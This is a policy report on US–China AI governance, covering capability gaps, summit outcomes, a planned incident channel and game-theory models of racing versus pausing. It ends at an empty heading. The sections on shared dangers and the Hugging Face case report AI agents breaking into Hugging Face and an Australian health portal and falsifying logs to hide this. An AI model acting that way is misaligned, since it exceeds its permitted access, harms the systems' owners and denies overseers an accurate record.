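# US–China cooperation on governing transformative AI: conditions for agreement and the role of signalling intent

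## What the two countries could agree on, and why rivals might want to

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each regards the other as its main rival. Cooperation on governing AI could range from a direct line for reporting accidents to a treaty that stops the training of new systems. In September 2026, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both countries had expressed concern about AI's risks. A month later, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that neither government seemed willing to slow down, although three American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) had backed some form of slowdown.

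Much of the argument concerns AI that does not exist yet. Transformative AI means AI able to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work, though the US government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, much more broadly for advanced AI in general. Frontier AI means the most capable AI at a given time, and the systems that qualify change every few months. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems.

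Governments care who builds transformative AI first partly because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in 2014, wrote of "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that AI would give even its first builder that much power. But believing it possible is enough to make a government worry about its rival's laboratories.

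That worry can grow through a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. Suppose one country trains an AI system to find flaws in its own power grid's software so that engineers can repair them. The same system can find flaws in a rival's grid. The rival cannot tell which use the first country intends, so it builds a similar system, and the first country now faces a danger that its own precaution helped create.

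### How close the two countries are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in data through December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other countries are further behind. In May 2025, a new model from the French company Mistral AI scored 135, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 142. A deal between the United States and China would therefore cover most developers near the frontier, and leaving out either one would miss a large share of them.

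Government tests from 2026 give similar figures. In April CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, its closest match was only four months older. An American agency has a stake in such findings, but DeepSeek's engineers reached a similar conclusion. In their technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, they concede that V4 trails the best models by three to six months.

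Other measures show the two countries almost level. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) cited an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models lagged by 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap nearly closed on Arena, where users vote between the answers of two models. These differences in score give little indication of how long China would take to catch up, and a test cannot separate good models if they all get nearly everything right. On high-school competition mathematics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 99. On a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 78. The harder tests and the estimates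 in months are probably better guides to how soon China could match a dangerous American system.

The gap between American and Chinese models also changes with each release. El Financiero reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, almost equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models in that one field. The gap may since have widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months, and reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. The index combines many tests, and its makers had just changed their method.

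The gap in compute is much larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute calculates that this advantage should by itself produce a lead in models of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of it by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The evidence that distillation recovers that much is weak. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true lead in models is about two months longer than release dates imply, since American companies often use their best systems internally for months before releasing them.

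### Why rivals might restrain themselves together

Some of the dangers can cross borders, whoever causes them, and reach rivals as well as allies. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A mild version has already happened. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI systems, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to reports cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

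Another shared danger is that terrorists or criminals could use AI to make weapons. Chinese developers often release their models openly, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it. CAISI found that it never refused in ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Users who run their own copy can also remove any safeguards it has. A group that used such a model to make a pathogen would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones.

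An accident could also start a conflict that neither government wanted. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, or got into the systems that control nuclear weapons, the victim might mistake the accident for an attack and strike back. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of a nuclear incident of this kind.

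Neither country can remove these dangers just by being careful itself, and the more careful one may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer failed to secure it. A state that forgoes or delays such a system loses ground to its rival, and terrorists can still get one from a careless laboratory in the rival country. The paper reports that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, expressed this fear when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

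Supporters of coordination conclude that restraint has to be mutual and that each side must be able to check the other's compliance. Both countries would then slow down somewhat without either losing its position relative to the other.

ChinaTalk disputes part of this. It argues that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States could exercise some restraint even without an agreement. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not end it. Longer safety testing before release might not shrink it at all, since Chinese developers would wait longer for new models to copy. If that is right, the United States has more room to act alone than Sacks allowed. That room is still limited, though, and slowing American development would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model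 of its own.

### Why a deal might be a mistake

Many in Washington would rather rely on a long lead over China than on its promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they have tightened controls on chips and stopped distillation. In the other, China is competitive close to the frontier, and the two sides are in a close, destabilising race. A country may not dare to stop and test its systems unless it is far ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The company has a commercial interest in controls on its Chinese competitors, whose models sell for a fraction of the price, but that interest does not affect whether the argument is sound.

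The weak point of a plan to gain a lead and then slow down is that nobody can say how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better, in which case it would never be time to slow down. A growing lead can also be dangerous because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to go to war before that happens.

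A more practical worry is that China might sign an agreement and carry on in secret. American officials would have to consider military data centres that are closed to inspectors. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states might stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. These problems apply to any signatory, and Chinese officials have the same reason to wonder about American military sites. China might also prolong negotiations to close a gap of about seven months, but that would work only if the United States held back during the talks, which nothing obliges it to do.

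Some critics object that the talks themselves legitimise a rival. Negotiating the rules of AI with Beijing treats an authoritarian government as a joint author of those rules, which may make it harder to rally allies against its use of AI for surveillance or in war. A direct line for accidents would give Beijing little legitimacy compared with a treaty that set the pace of AI development for all other countries.

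Beijing may see limits as a way to preserve American dominance, since a country that is behind has more to lose from standing still. Baker and colleagues quote a view from the Chinese debate on AI rules that failing to develop is "the greatest threat to security".

How justified the suspicion is depends on what an agreement would limit. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage of 16 to one. A cap on the compute used to train any single model would constrain the United States first. According to Epoch AI's rough estimates for 2025, training the American model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while training China's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about 33 times fewer. A cap between those two numbers would let China catch up, so Washington would object to it.

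### From warnings to a pause

The possible agreements run from the least demanding to the most:

1. Incident warnings: each government tells the other about serious AI accidents or attacks that could affect it.
2. Shared testing methods: both countries measure in the same way whether, say, a model helps people to make biological weapons.
3. Human control of weapons: a person, and never an AI system, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and perhaps other weapons too.
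4. Limits on particular uses: for example, neither country uses AI to attack the other's hospitals or nuclear command systems.
5. Limits on training: nobody trains a model with more than a fixed amount of compute.
6. A pause: both countries stop developing more capable AI until they agree that it is safe to go on.

Even the first item on the list, a channel for incident warnings, takes work. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The need for inspection grows further down the list, because a side loses little if its partner ignores a warning channel but may lose its position if it keeps to a limit on training that its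 partner secretly breaks.

Under the limit on training that Barnett describes, states would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The restriction on research is included because efficiency gains erode any fixed limit on compute. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Training is the stage to control because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and once copies exist, nobody can prove that they have all been deleted. Slowing development and halting it require largely the same measures, so moving from a limit to a pause is mainly a political decision.

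The two governments are a long way from either. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Baker and colleagues say the governments could change their minds faster after an AI-aided terrorist attack or a near-disaster, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed Washington and Moscow towards cooperation on nuclear weapons.

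## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American presidents discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in at least five meetings. These produced a few sentences about keeping humans in control, official talks that have barely begun, and a plan for an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about AI accidents and attacks. The two sides often describe the same meeting differently, so it helps to compare their accounts.

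### The Biden years

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials did so once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

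Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima in November 2024, agreeing that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted two years later. The two governments did not say how either could check that the other was complying. They also set no limits on AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, such as in software that detects incoming missiles. The commitment would still be met if a leader ordered a launch because such software had raised a false alarm.

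### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed during the visit that their governments would start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

AI moved up the agenda partly because Anthropic had given selected users access to Mythos, a new American model, shortly before the summit, raising fears of much more capable cyberattacks. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. It then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave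 Beijing a real incentive to support common rules on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. But she also expected China to speed up its work on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, while regulating them.

American and Chinese accounts of the talks' purpose differed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Washington would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values on this" and then take them to the rest of the world. He also doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading the AI race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, gave a more cooperative account, saying the summit had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Fudan does not speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese officials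 have since described the AI talks similarly, as an exchange between equals.

### Washington, September 2026

Officials held the first session just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries' trade negotiating teams, already led by China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and Bessent, met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry said that they had set up an AI dialogue under the trade negotiations and had already exchanged views on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 21 September, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to meet again and that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

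Putting AI under the trade negotiations gives it two senior officials who meet often and report to their presidents. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and minerals, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, however, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". He neither confirmed that China opposed limits nor proposed any.

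The written results were closer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the White House and China's State Council. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised that exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had guessed in July that the two sides would start by agreeing on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Neither passage defines such terms.

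The White House called the coming November session the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account that one had already taken place. Some coverage treated the November session as the first. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Beijing gave the talks a wider purpose than Washington did. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent suggested narrower topics, including how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep terrorists and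 criminals from gaining cyber and biological weapons. The two governments can discuss these topics without settling what the UN should do.

### "Artificial" or "super" intelligence

Washington announced the talks as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing announced them as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. Bessent was still calling them the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" on the Monday of the summit week, four days before the White House used the new name.

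The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. According to Mint, it said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence", so Beijing seems to have avoided an argument with Trump without adopting his term.

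The name could cause trouble once the channel opens. By "SI", the US government means something broader than what researchers call superintelligence, but readers can easily miss the difference. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, explained Bessent's "SI" as "superintelligence". Nobody is known to have built superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so if "SI incidents" meant only that, there would be nothing to report through the channel. The governments could avoid the problem by listing the kinds of incident they mean.

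### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", Sputnik reported. Testing before release was not in the September announcements, and including it would take the talks beyond warnings about accidents. Bessent also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts to improve the governance of AI were indispensable, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026).

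Trump had softened his public position by then. In September he had written that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. Before leaving for Asia, he told CBS he did not mind guardrails, so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. Trump then told NBC they had agreed that safeguards, at least on a minimal basis, were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* and the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* both include this exchange and credit it to Reuters. The exchange gives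 Trump's account of the conversation and does not commit either government to any particular safeguard.

Bessent made a bigger claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should start "without a human being involved".

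These versions would allow different things. If a general approved an attack by a thousand drones that then chose their own targets, the last version would permit it because a human was involved in starting the operation. The first would forbid it because choosing a target is also a military decision. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

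The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), following the state news agency Xinhua. Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but the Romanian report lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform.

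Bessent may still have described the conversation correctly. Xi had accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024, and "under human control" is broad enough to cover other weapons. But China has not publicly confirmed the wider military rule, so the United States would find it hard to accuse China of breaking it.

The rule would also conflict with some of what China's armed forces want from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, told VOA that these forces hope to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer who has seconds to approve each recommendation is involved in the decision but has little chance to notice a mistake.

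### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical of the commitments, but the governments have announced few details. On 10 November Bessent described it as still being set up. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Setting up a direct link, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, is easier than making it useful. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research centre, had told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's value would depend on its staff and on how much each government cared about it.

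A warning would normally begin with a company, since its engineers are likely to know before anyone else that a system has misbehaved, so Triolo wants domestic reporting rules in place first. American developers have promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Those steps could help a company notice an incident, but they do not legally require it to tell the government.

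Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings and many more of them, so staff may overlook an important one among the minor reports. Chan's would produce fewer warnings, but some would arrive only after the damage had occurred.

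An agreed threshold would also let each government draw conclusions from not receiving a message, when it could otherwise infer almost nothing. If a Chinese power station failed and Washington sent no message, Beijing could infer that Washington either knew of no American system behind the failure or was breaking the agreement.

Technical staff would have to write and read the messages. Triolo suggests placing these staff in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Both sides would need to know each other's terms well enough to agree on what an agent had done, and each would need someone on duty at all hours, because an agent can keep spreading while officials wait for a meeting.

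Their messages would also have to omit some details, because a full account of an incident could reveal how capable an unreleased model is or describe a software flaw that the other country's hackers could use. Triolo says that the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that its durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. One workable approach would be to share what the other side needs to recognise and block the agent, but not how the agent works.

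Most incidents could stay with technical staff, but Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants leaders to hear quickly of nuclear incidents and those involving similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The first reports of an incident may not show which it was, so staff may have to alert a leader before they know.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

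The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows how these steps might go in practice. According to OpenAI's August technical report and press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

A reporting rule that applied only to AI developers would have produced no warning before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. A rule that also applied to victims could have produced a warning by 16 July, though only that someone had broken in. The domestic rules Triolo calls for would therefore work better if they covered the companies that AI systems attack as well as those that build the systems.

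Whether Washington should then have told Beijing depends on the threshold. Under Triolo's test it should have, because an agent had entered computers in one of the two countries without permission. Under Chan's it probably did not need to, unless the break-in caused serious economic damage. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, but China had a reason to want to know, because Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face and the agents might have moved on to other targets. The breach of Australia's health data portal is a clearer case, because Beijing would surely have expected a call if the portal had been Chinese.

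In a useful message on 20 July, American staff would have said when the agents were active, which internet addresses they had used, how to recognise their traffic and whether OpenAI had stopped them. Because the agents had falsified logs, the staff would also have had to say which parts of the account they could not yet confirm, and to send corrections later. They could have withheld details of any flaw the agents exploited until companies had fixed it.

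The incident would not have needed a call between presidents, but it might have if the same agents had entered the control system of a Chinese power grid. Hundreds of agents breaking in together and covering their tracks could look to Chinese engineers like an American intelligence operation. An early warning with details that helped the engineers shut the agents out would make the innocent explanation more believable, but would not prove it, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident.

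### Whether the talks can go further

Chris McGuire doubts that US–China relations allow for much more than the September results, and the record so far gives his view some support. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended after one session. The 2026 agreements require little of either country, and neither has accepted a limit on the systems it may build.

But McGuire also told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and could serve as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes each side less afraid of the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. This would not require either government to trust the other. It could also make the channel easier to set up, since officials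 who disagree about what is dangerous will struggle to set a threshold for reporting it.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a more ambitious next subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's interest in comparing tests suggests that Washington might discuss it. A common requirement would be much harder to agree on than an exchange of methods, because each government would have to impose it on its own companies.

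UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said the two sides had confirmed the second session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether they met that day. Relations had become more strained by the start of December. China's commerce ministry complained of American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and the new restrictions on remote computing, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

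Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported. Trade is likely to take up much of their time because the truce is due to expire less than four weeks later. They could still make progress on the incident channel by naming the office in each country that will answer it.

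## When restraint serves both countries' interests

Critics of a pause in AI development argue that neither government will ever accept one, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when the critics are right.

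### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race or hold back, and neither knows what the other will do. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety in order to build very powerful AI first. Each country then faces one of four outcomes:

- N: neither country races.
- UR: it races alone.
- R: both race.
- UN: it holds back while its rival races.

People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with the payoffs below, listing the American payoff first in each pair.

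| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back.

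Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the true situation looks more like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. But if China holds back, the United States now gets 5 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when mutual restraint becomes worth more than racing alone, or N greater than UR. Making a mutual race more dangerous does not bring about this change. With R at 1 and the other payoffs as in the first table, each country would still race.

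To reach its final numbers, the paper first lowers R from 2 to 1 because hurrying adds to the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. It then lowers UR from 4 to 3 because a lead in AI may not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Slightly better AI may not be enough to defeat a country with slightly worse AI, and a country that is losing could steal its rival's model or sabotage its data centres. Finally, the paper raises N from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate can also work together on safety and are less likely to end up at war.

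That last step is the easiest to dispute. Without it, N and UR are both 3, and a government that fully trusted its rival would still have no reason to prefer restraint. The extra two points depend on cooperation working well, which is part of what the sceptics deny.

A mutual race might also be worse than letting the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction could be much worse than foreign domination, but they leave this possibility out of their tables. A government that thought a mutual race was worse than letting its rival win, and that also preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, would hold back whatever its rival did and would not need an agreement.

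### How sure a state must be

In a trust dilemma, a government needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. The payoffs determine how much. Let *p* be the probability, as Washington sees it, that China holds back. The United States can then expect:

- from holding back, *p* × N + (1 − *p*) × UN
- from racing, *p* × UR + (1 − *p*) × R

Holding back is at least as good as racing when

*p* × (N − UR) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (R − UN).

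The left side is what the United States gains by trusting a China that does hold back, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is what it loses by trusting a China that races. Provided that N is greater than UR, this rearranges to

*p* ≥ (R − UN) / ((N − UR) + (R − UN)).

With the numbers in the second table, the threshold is (1 − 0) / ((5 − 3) + (1 − 0)), or one third. Restraint is therefore a reasonable bet for Washington even if it thinks China is twice as likely to race as to hold back. If being left behind means subjugation, so that UN is −5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 6/8, and Washington has to be 75 per cent sure that China will hold back.

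Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. If a race by one country or both endangers both of them, and this lowers UR, R and UN by 2 each while N stays at 5, the threshold drops from one third to one fifth. A government that mainly fears the AI therefore needs much less trust before it holds back than one that mainly fears its rival's victory.

None of these figures is an estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not calculate a threshold, and they warn that only the order of their numbers matters. The order distinguishes the two games but does not determine how much trust a government needs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a trust dilemma. It illustrates the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind, which give a threshold of one ninth. The paper argues that the trust required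 falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race, so checks on compliance need not be perfect.

The formula also treats China's choice as independent of America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, because it concludes that restraint is hopeless. If so, the formula overstates the value of racing, because a country that races is less likely to be the only one racing.

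### When one country is ahead

The payoffs so far are the same for both countries, although the United States has the lead. Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, built a model in which one state can be ahead. Their paper of May 2026 has not been through peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has four variables:

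- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, taking into account compute, research progress and the size of its economy.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both countries. A cost of 3 means that it would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good.
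- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

In this model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses moves more slowly, but if it wins, its superintelligence is completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Any pause is temporary, since one of the two states still builds superintelligence in the end.

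Roussel and colleagues base their assumption of 15 per cent on surveys with widely varying answers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk matters at least as much, and it favours pausing.

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the lowest level in the paper's charts. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. If both race, the extra speed cancels out, so each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and both face a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

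Which choice is better depends on how much a state fears losing control. In this example, if the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply once the cost of losing control is above about 1.6. If the rival races, it has to be above about 8.9. Anywhere between those two costs, the states are in a trust dilemma, and putting the model's payoffs into the threshold formula shows how much confidence each would need:

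| Cost of losing control | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79 per cent |
| 3 | 48 per cent |
| 5 | 20 per cent |

If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, a mutual pause would not be stable until the cost reached about 2.9.

Once one state can be ahead, Roussel and colleagues find four situations:

| Situation | Leading state | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
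| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |

Racing is most tempting near parity because a burst of speed is then most likely to decide who wins. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while its rival pauses would raise that to 97 per cent, a small gain for a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The trailing state could raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If the winner takes everything, a state that expects to lose has little to protect by being careful.

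With that gap between them, both states race if they rate the harm from losing control below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead makes a mutual race less likely than parity does, but it also raises the level of harm at which the trailing state will join a pause, from 1.6 to 3.6. This is a problem for the plan to gain a long lead and then slow down, because China might see the slowdown as its best chance to catch up.

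The model cannot show which situation the United States and China are in. Its capability gap has no units, so nobody can convert a lead of seven months, or 16 times as much compute, into a position on its charts. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is limited room for a pause at present.

Changing the other two variables might create more room for restraint. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which two equal states could both pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8, because losing is less bad. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues say this is because neither side can be certain that a sprint would succeed. In their formulas, however, one side always succeeds, so the variable measures how much luck decides the winner. They have not modelled the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence.

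### Where the models disagree

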